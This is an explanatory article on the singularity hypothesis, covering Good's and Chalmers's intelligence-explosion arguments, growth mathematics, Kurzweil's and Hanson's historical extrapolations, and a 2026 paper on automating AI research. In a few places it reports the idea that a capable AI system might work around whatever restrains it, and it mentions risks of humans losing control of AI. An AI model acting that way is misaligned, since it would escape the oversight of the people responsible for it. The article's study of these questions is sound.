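# The technological singularity hypothesis: the intelligence-explosion argument, its disputed dates and its economic conditions

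## What the singularity hypothesis says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress accelerates beyond human prediction or control. In most versions of the hypothesis, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI): people build machines that can design machines, those machines design better ones in less time, and after enough rounds people no longer set the pace of change. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers dispute nearly every step of this argument. Part of the dispute is about the word "singularity" itself, which writers have used for several claims, not all of them compatible.

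### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no usable value, often because its value grows without limit as it approaches that point. The earliest known application of the word to human history is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of a friend and fellow mathematician who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence, proposed no mechanism and did not mention intelligent machines. Later writers often credit the phrase to von Neumann, but Ulam gives the sentence as his own summary, although he quotes von Neumann directly elsewhere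 on the same page.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the term its present meaning. In an account reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he says he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, then wrote about 900 words on it for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He argued in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Stephen Hawking, quoted in the Long Now Foundation's account of the metaphor, wrote that the laws of science and the ability to predict would both break down at such a centre. Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist. He thought writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting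 a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: a computer, a large network together with its users, an intimate link between a person and a computer, or a biological improvement of the brain. He argued that whichever came first would drive progress faster than people can, and that this progress could include making still greater intelligences on a still shorter schedule. He compared this with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would gain a similar lead over humans.

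Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress carried very far. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge argued, the world would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity. He wrote that if he were wrong, computer hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would be left with very powerful machines, a golden age, and an end to progress.

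### Three claims under one name

The word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted its users into three schools. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

The *accelerating change* school argues that because technology helps to produce more technology, the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, precise enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil among its advocates.

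The *event horizon* version of the hypothesis, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, from within which no light escapes. According to this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on those brains, the future will be different in kind. In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as that mind.

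An *intelligence explosion* begins when technology makes minds that are better at making minds, creating a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average above 1, the chain keeps growing until it meets some limit, whereas at 0.9 a first improvement leads to about nine more in total before the chain dies out.

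The core claims support one another. Smarter machines would be one way for technology to speed up its own progress, and they would also make the future harder to foresee. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If nothing can be known about the world after that arrival, the forecast is worthless. If an explosion follows the arrival, the forecast is far too slow, because the designers would by then think at the speed of transistors and would outpace Moore's law. The event horizon and the explosion also conflict, because expecting a rapid ascent to the limits of physics means predicting something about the world beyond the horizon.

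Yudkowsky counts himself in the explosion school, so he is not a neutral judge, but the division is sound even without his endorsement. The weakest of the strong claims is the event horizon school's, that the future past the singularity is unknowable. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. Yet a weak player who cannot predict those moves can still be very confident of losing. Vinge himself wavered. In 1993 he offered guesses about what superhuman minds would be like and whether people could confine them, but in 1995 he told *Wired*, in an interview that Elon University keeps in its record of predictions, that things are "completely unknowable" past the singularity.

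### Human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

*Human-level AI* usually means a machine that performs about as well as a person across most intellectual tasks. The definition is loose because there is no agreed measure of intelligence. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, points out in his mathematical study *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that benchmarks measure many separate capabilities, with no accepted way to weight and combine them into one score. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a definition of intelligence as the power to bring about preferred outcomes divided by the resources used, so if two systems achieve equal results, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent.

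A feedback loop in AI research does not require AI to match the full range of human abilities. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a narrower threshold, at which AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. A system could pass this threshold and still be bad at nursing or negotiation. Passing it would not put researchers out of work at once, because regulation or slow adoption could keep them employed.

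*Superintelligence* is an intelligence that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual activity. Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak version. The weak version might still be enough to speed up research, since a fast mind of human quality could do a year's thinking in an afternoon.

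*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then contribute more. Definitions vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues observe that some people apply the phrase to any technology that helps to improve itself, which would include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a process with no human work left in it. Ord uses it for everything from a little AI help with human research to full automation, and for loops that fizzle out as well as those that run away. This broad definition has the advantage of leaving open whether an explosion follows.

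In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish weak self-improvement, where a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, where it gets better at improving itself. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind. They describe self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it might drive, and the singularity as the supposed end state.

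### Three patterns of growth

Under *exponential* growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. Growth is *faster than exponential* when the percentage keeps rising. *Singular* growth is an extreme form in which the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If the pattern continued, the quantity would become infinite at a definite date.

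The table shows how many years each pattern takes to reach a given multiple of the starting value when the first doubling always takes two years.

| Multiple of the starting value | Exponential: every doubling takes 2 years | Faster than exponential: doubling number n takes 2/n years | Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
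| 32 | 10 | 4.57 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |
| 1,048,576 | 40 | 7.20 | 3.999996 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 4 |

The singular column follows a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, published in 1985 and that Ord retells. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then makes these systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow.

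After three doublings the two faster patterns are only two months apart, so an observer partway through one would struggle to tell which it was. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but the capability would never become infinite if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. He argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth.

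Economists usually write the feedback as dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, where A is the capability or efficiency of AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how much a higher level of A speeds up further gains. Growth is exponential when r equals 1 and slower when r is below 1. When r is even slightly above 1, growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite at a finite date. The formula therefore cannot produce the growth in the middle column of the table, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord shows that this limitation comes from the choice of formula. If A log A replaces A<sup>r</sup>, growth is doubly exponential, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially, but A stays finite at every date. Although Kurzweil is associated with the singularity, he preferred this form because he could not see how a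 finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

When the speed of improvement depends only on the present level A, so that dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Growth is singular exactly when these times, added up from the present level to infinity, have a finite total. Starting from A = 1, the total is 1 for f(A) = A<sup>2</sup> and infinite for f(A) = A.

### Why the infinite value is not a forecast

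The same equation, dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, stops giving meaningful values after a finite time. With time in years and a starting value of 1, its solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10 after 0.9 of a year and 100 after 0.99. The solution is undefined at one year, and at two years it gives −1, which is meaningless as a level of capability. Solomonoff's model becomes implausible even before its critical date, because the twenty-first doubling would have to take about one minute, and someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time.

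Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects the value to actually become infinite. Physicists often treat a singularity in an equation as a sign that something the equation omits must take over at that point, and he recommends reading these models the same way. For AI, the omitted factor might be a limit on capability or a minimum time for each pass through the loop. An infinite value can also result from the choice of measure. If a machine's error rate on one kind of task falls to zero, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although it has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

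Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI is improving exponentially therefore means little without a stated scale.

None of this refutes the singularity hypothesis. An equation that fails at a millionfold gain may still describe the first ten-thousandfold gain quite well. Growth could also cause upheaval without being singular. If AI research ran at a constant ten times its human pace, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

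### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Definitions of "intelligence explosion" differ. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses "intelligence explosion" much more broadly, for rapid and accelerating AI progress, and distinguishes the types by what AI must improve: software alone, software and chip designs, or software, chip designs and the factories that make the chips.

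An economist can therefore think an intelligence explosion very unlikely while another researcher thinks it probable, even if they agree on every number. The looser usage is closer to the original one. The statistician I. J. Good, who coined the phrase in 1965, wrote that machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind, but did not require it to become infinite.

### What divides the competing views

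There are two main arguments for the singularity hypothesis. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The other argument, which Kurzweil popularized, is that technology has been accelerating for a long time and will continue to do so. Economists who study research reply that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so each gain takes more effort than the last. The writer Martin Ford objects that automating ordinary jobs would put so many people out of work that too few could buy what the machines produce, and investment would stop before anyone built a machine capable of improving itself.

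These views differ on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one at least as large or the gains fade. They also differ on how quickly a round of improvement can go when experiments, chip-making and training all take time. Other disagreements concern what share of AI research AI systems already do, who would pay for the rest, and whether and when the wider economy would speed up along with the laboratories. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Even with strong feedback, if every round took at least a year, growth could be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. Similarly, AI that became very good at improving AI might for some time do little for farming or medicine.

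## The argument that machines improving machines would cause an explosion

The mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his 1951 prediction that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, explained how this could happen in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

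### Good's argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the wording that later writers quote. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
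4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 follows from the definition and step 2. Good never states step 4, but as Ord points out, Good's argument depends on it. Good calls step 5 unquestionable, but he has not shown enough to justify that confidence. Even if every machine in an endless series were better than its designer, the total gain could be small if the improvements shrank quickly enough.

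Good also assumed that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. Vinge quotes a sentence in which Good says this was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. Good expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them all.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

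Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued for the steps that Good had taken for granted. Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, wanted opponents to have to say exactly which premise they rejected. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

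1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. The dates are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

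Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Someone could resist these arguments by holding that the brain relies on processes no machine can reproduce, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which avoids the question of whether such a system would be conscious.

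The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can refine the process to reliably produce geniuses. Similarly, a more faithful brain simulation would only be a more faithful copy. With a learning algorithm, however, engineers can try to improve the algorithm or extend its training.

The explosion in Good's argument comes from the third premise, which Chalmers derives from the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence is more than a hundred times its starting level by the 49th generation. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, every machine is still better than its designer, but none ever gets more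 than about 21 per cent above the starting level. Later critics of the thesis include the philosopher David Thorstad.

The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, for long enough to reach superintelligence. Chalmers gives little evidence for it. He observes that Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing also drew on other people's mathematics and engineering, and a comparison between two people is weak evidence of how gains would change over fifty generations of machines. Chalmers also concedes that the argument will fail on some scales, such as a logarithmic one, and he restricts it to measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

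For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, he restates the argument using a narrower ability, such as programming. If better programmers could create proportionately better programmers, programming ability would explode. So would any other ability that rises with it, which might include scientific reasoning but need not include wisdom.

### Where the argument could fail

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A *structural* obstacle would mean that no important ability amplifies itself. This could be because humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, because they cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves, or because returns diminish. He regards diminishing returns as the most serious structural obstacle. A *correlation* obstacle would mean that some ability explodes but the abilities people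 care about do not rise with it.

*Manifestation* obstacles are the defeaters. Some are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational: people might lose interest in building AI, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. The AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, because people designed them that way or because they concluded that a successor would not be in their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, but he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

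The main objections to the singularity hypothesis attack different parts of the argument.

| Objection | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Progress gets harder, so each gain takes more research than the last | The proportionality thesis, and so the move from AI+ to AI++ |
| Experiments, chip-making and training take time | That AI++ would come soon after AI+ |
| Some research tasks resist automation | That a machine would surpass people at all the work of designing machines |
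| Mass unemployment would end investment first, as Martin Ford argues | That people would use their capacity to build such a machine |
| The wider economy would not speed up along with AI research | That other important abilities and activities would rise with the ability to design AI |

Ford's objection could be correct even if Good and Chalmers were right about everything that happens once the machine exists. The objection that progress gets harder doesn't depend on a shortage of money or enthusiasm.

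### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. An AI system can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more or better in the next round. Yudkowsky calls the size of this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment, and argues that researchers should try to work out how it behaves instead of picking a historical event that AI seems to resemble.

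He develops his earlier comparison with a chain reaction with figures from the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, as fission products broke down. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding delay is the time between finding an improvement and using it, which might be very short for a rewritten program but would be years for a chip that needed a new factory.

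Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain needs exponentially more computing, so self-improvement soon peters out. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are only slightly better than break-even, and AI gradually speeds up a world economy in which no single system matters much. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in an online debate that began in 2008 and that they later published as a book. In an "intelligence explosion", the outcome Yudkowsky defends, returns are large and arrive quickly.

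One of his reasons is that agriculture, science and computers made people more productive, but people could never use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent. He also cites human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is greatly oversimplified. It is also weak evidence, because evolution doesn't design brains the way an engineer would.

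His argument from computer chips is better. Human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, doubled the power of chips every couple of years. If the engineers ran on those chips, as in Solomonoff's model, chips should improve faster than before. There would be no speedup only if chip design became much harder just as machines took over, which would be a strange coincidence. A critic can reply that the historical trend did not come from a constant research effort. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips, although computing power grew faster than the cost of the research.

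Other cases on his list suggest that progress would fizzle out instead. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only steady gains in its rating. Scientists publish exponentially more papers, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He answers that no single law covers all these cases and that a good theory would have to explain each of them. He treats finding such a theory as an open problem.

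Yudkowsky also sets aside Chalmers's motivational defeaters. He asks how fast a system could improve if it were trying to improve as fast as possible, because nobody needs to restrain a process that is slow anyway. He adds that most goals would give a system a reason to become more capable. A capable AI system might look for a way around whatever was holding it back, unlike a pile of uranium bricks, which does not push out a neutron-absorbing rod.

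### Effort divided by resistance

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of one chapter, summarizes the ratio as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort.

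Suppose a system has a capability of 10 points and does all the work of improving itself, supplying one unit of effort a year for each point. If a further point takes 10 units of effort, the system gains one point in a year, or 10 per cent. When it reaches 20 points, it supplies 20 units a year, and how fast it improves then depends on how the effort needed for a further point has changed.

| Cost of one more point at a capability of 20 | Points gained per year | Growth per year |
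|---|---|---|
| 5 units (the problem has become easier) | 4 | 20% |
| 10 units (no change) | 2 | 10% |
| 20 units | 1 | 5% |
| 40 units | 0.5 | 2.5% |

Growth in this example is only exponential even when the problem gets no harder. The growth rate would rise only if the problem got easier or effort rose faster than capability.

Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). One contributor to *Superintelligence 6* thought his case for the faster speeds was weak. Part of it relied on "overhangs", which are stocks of computing power or human knowledge that a new system could exploit at once. The contributor objected that each overhang would give only one boost, and that AI developers had probably used them up already. The case for speed would then have to rest on an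 enormous increase in effort, as many more people entered the field and the system later took over most of the work.

### Why software alone might be enough

An increase in effort on that scale is easier to imagine in software than in chip-making. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on explosions that would need no new hardware. A developer can use an improved AI system to work on the next improvement almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to manufacture and to build facilities for. Software gains can also be large. Yudkowsky reports that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 earned a rating about 500 points higher than Deep Blue's while running on about a fifth of the computing power.

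A company that has trained a model can also run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas training a new human researcher takes decades. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers those copies could equal. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

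If researchers then halve the computing each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Copies can also share what they learn more easily than people can, because a company can install an improved model everywhere by replacing a file, while a scientist has to teach a new technique to each colleague. Yudkowsky points out that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he calculates that a mind running a million times faster than a human one could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. His argument is about what physics permits, and no one has a design for such a mind. The speedup would also apply only to thinking, so experiments would still take as long as they do now.

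Having many copies also has limits, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Chan and colleagues add that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

### The September 2026 paper

Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark help run companies that are trying to automate their own research, so they know that work firsthand but also have a commercial stake in how people see it.

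The authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress so fast that years of advances take months or less. They argue that AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster, and that this workforce then builds still better systems. Similar loops have existed before, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. They argue that this loop might differ in how much of the work AI would do. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, records a sharp division over today's AI-assisted research. Some observers see it as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others consider it as mundane as the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

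The authors consider an explosion possible and describe the evidence as preliminary. Their most confident conclusion is that diminishing returns would probably not prevent one. On the estimates they use, AI progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, if no other bottleneck intervened. They warn that these estimates rely on limited data and simplified models.

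The authors call the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Training data could also run short. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers quickly, whereas feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. The authors have a theoretical result about tasks that are hard to automate, but no measurements of which tasks those will be. They also have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as large training runs that can take three months or more, would delay progress.

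They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with what researchers know so far. This claim is modest, because a slower outcome is consistent with the same evidence. They judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They give no probability for an explosion. Writing separately in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. His forecast is for full automation, which might or might not lead to an explosion.

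The authors expect large benefits if an explosion happens, including cures that arrive years or decades early. They also identify three dangers. Capabilities might advance faster than society could adapt. People might lose control of AI systems as they took less part in building them. And a state, company or branch of government with a sudden lead might escape the checks on its power. But they also say superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

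They want governments to prepare in advance, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun. They suggest that governments consider measures such as safety conditions that companies must meet before expanding automated research, limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and ways to verify international agreements. They also recommend emergency plans and stronger defences against misuse. They acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

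Their first priority is information, because AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. The authors propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between human researchers, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would help economists estimate whether returns to research are high enough for the feedback to sustain itself. The authors also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies.

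## The argument from accelerating history

Good's argument depends on a machine that can design a better machine. Another argument for the singularity hypothesis extrapolates from history. Technology and the economy have been speeding up for thousands of years, and if the pattern continues, this century will bring more change than all earlier ones put together. This argument requires reliable measurements of the past and a reason to expect the pattern to hold, but not an explanation of how a machine could improve itself.

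### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argued that every evolutionary process speeds up, because the methods produced by one stage help to create the next. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to develop and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, whereas fundamental changes in technology now take only a few years. As a technology becomes more useful, people also spend more on developing it, which speeds up its development further.

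His best evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows how many calculations a second each machine could do per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the points curve upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

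These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a levelling off. He expects a new technology to take over each time one levels off, and thought three-dimensional circuits would replace flat chips by about 2019.

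Critics compare this growth to that of rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply exponentially until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technology's resources don't run out in the same way, because each generation of tools helps people design the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing new options. He thinks the physical limits of matter and energy won't constrain growth this century. His argument gives good reason to expect people to look for a successor to an exhausted technology, but his evidence that they will find one in time is weaker, since it consists of four past transitions between technologies in one industry.

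### Why Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity

Kurzweil's mathematical model assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to that computing power. This gives dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, so the feedback alone does not shorten the doubling time. Kurzweil therefore adds spending on computing, N, which he assumes grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = cNW. The growth rate cN now rises exponentially, so W grows doubly exponentially.

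The curve Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data has a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000. If the curve continued, the doubling time would fall to about four months in 2100 but never reach zero. Kurzweil writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". What he calls the Singularity would look like a sudden break only to people who could not keep up.

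The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Kurzweil calls the first one conservative, because innovations usually multiply computing power instead of adding to it. But if each further unit of knowledge doubled computing power, the same feedback would produce a mathematical singularity, an infinite value at a finite date. The acceleration also depends on growth in spending, N, without which his equations would give only ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil expects spending to keep rising because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but his equations assume that N grows exponentially instead of deriving its growth from that feedback.

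### Objections to the curves and the chart of milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because a standard S-curve at 1 per cent of its ceiling still has 99 per cent of its initial percentage growth rate, and at 10 per cent of its ceiling it has 90 per cent. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, so he and Modis disagree about whether the whole succession of technologies also has a ceiling. The percentage growth rate of a standard S-curve only falls, whereas that of computing power rose for most of a century. This counts against the simplest version of Modis's objection, though a ceiling could still lie ahead.

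Kurzweil also wrote of the "knee" of the curve, where growth turns sharply upwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential curve has no knee. A quantity that doubles every year seems to take off around year 7 on a chart that ends at year 10, and around year 17 on a chart that ends at year 20. The curve's shape therefore does not show when a singularity will begin. To date it, Kurzweil needs a separate standard, such as the speed at which people can understand new developments.

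His best-known chart has a more serious problem. It plots how long ago each milestone happened, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall roughly along a straight line towards the present. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that the same chart drawn at an earlier date would have pointed to that date instead. Arithmetic explains much of this. If a milestone happened 100 years ago and another has happened since, the gap between them must be less than 100 years. So the gaps have to shrink as the milestones approach the date of the chart, whether or not history is accelerating.

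Other critics accused Kurzweil of picking milestones that fitted his line. He responded by plotting 15 lists of major events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found a similar trend. This is a fair answer to the charge that he chose the events himself, but it doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because the same arithmetic applies to all 15 lists and their compilers may all have remembered recent events in finer detail than ancient ones.

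### Hanson's growth modes

Using world economic output avoids some of these problems, because economists can compare its growth rate with the size of the economy instead of counting back from today. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits three periods of exponential growth, called modes, to two million years of estimated output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
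|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | No earlier economy | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times | More than 9.2 |

When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. The 6.3 years in the table is the doubling time he expected industry to reach after a slow transition with its midpoint in 2020. If the next mode brought a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of the first noticeable change, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

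Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that machines able to do most mental work as well as people could start the next one, partly because companies could add them quickly. The machines would not need to keep getting more intelligent.

Two speed-ups are very little evidence for such a precise forecast. Even if every speed-up came from the same probability distribution, the chance that a third would fall between the first two is only one in three. Hanson adds a third speed-up by comparing the growth of the foraging economy with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. But he acknowledges that brain growth is not obviously economic growth. With three speed-ups, the chance that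 the next would fall within their range is still one in two. These odds also assume that there will be another transition.

The forecast also changes with the model. An earlier draft, which Hanson (1998) announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. When he later used a sum of four exponentials instead of his preferred three-mode model, the range was about two and a half weeks to four years. In a revision of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

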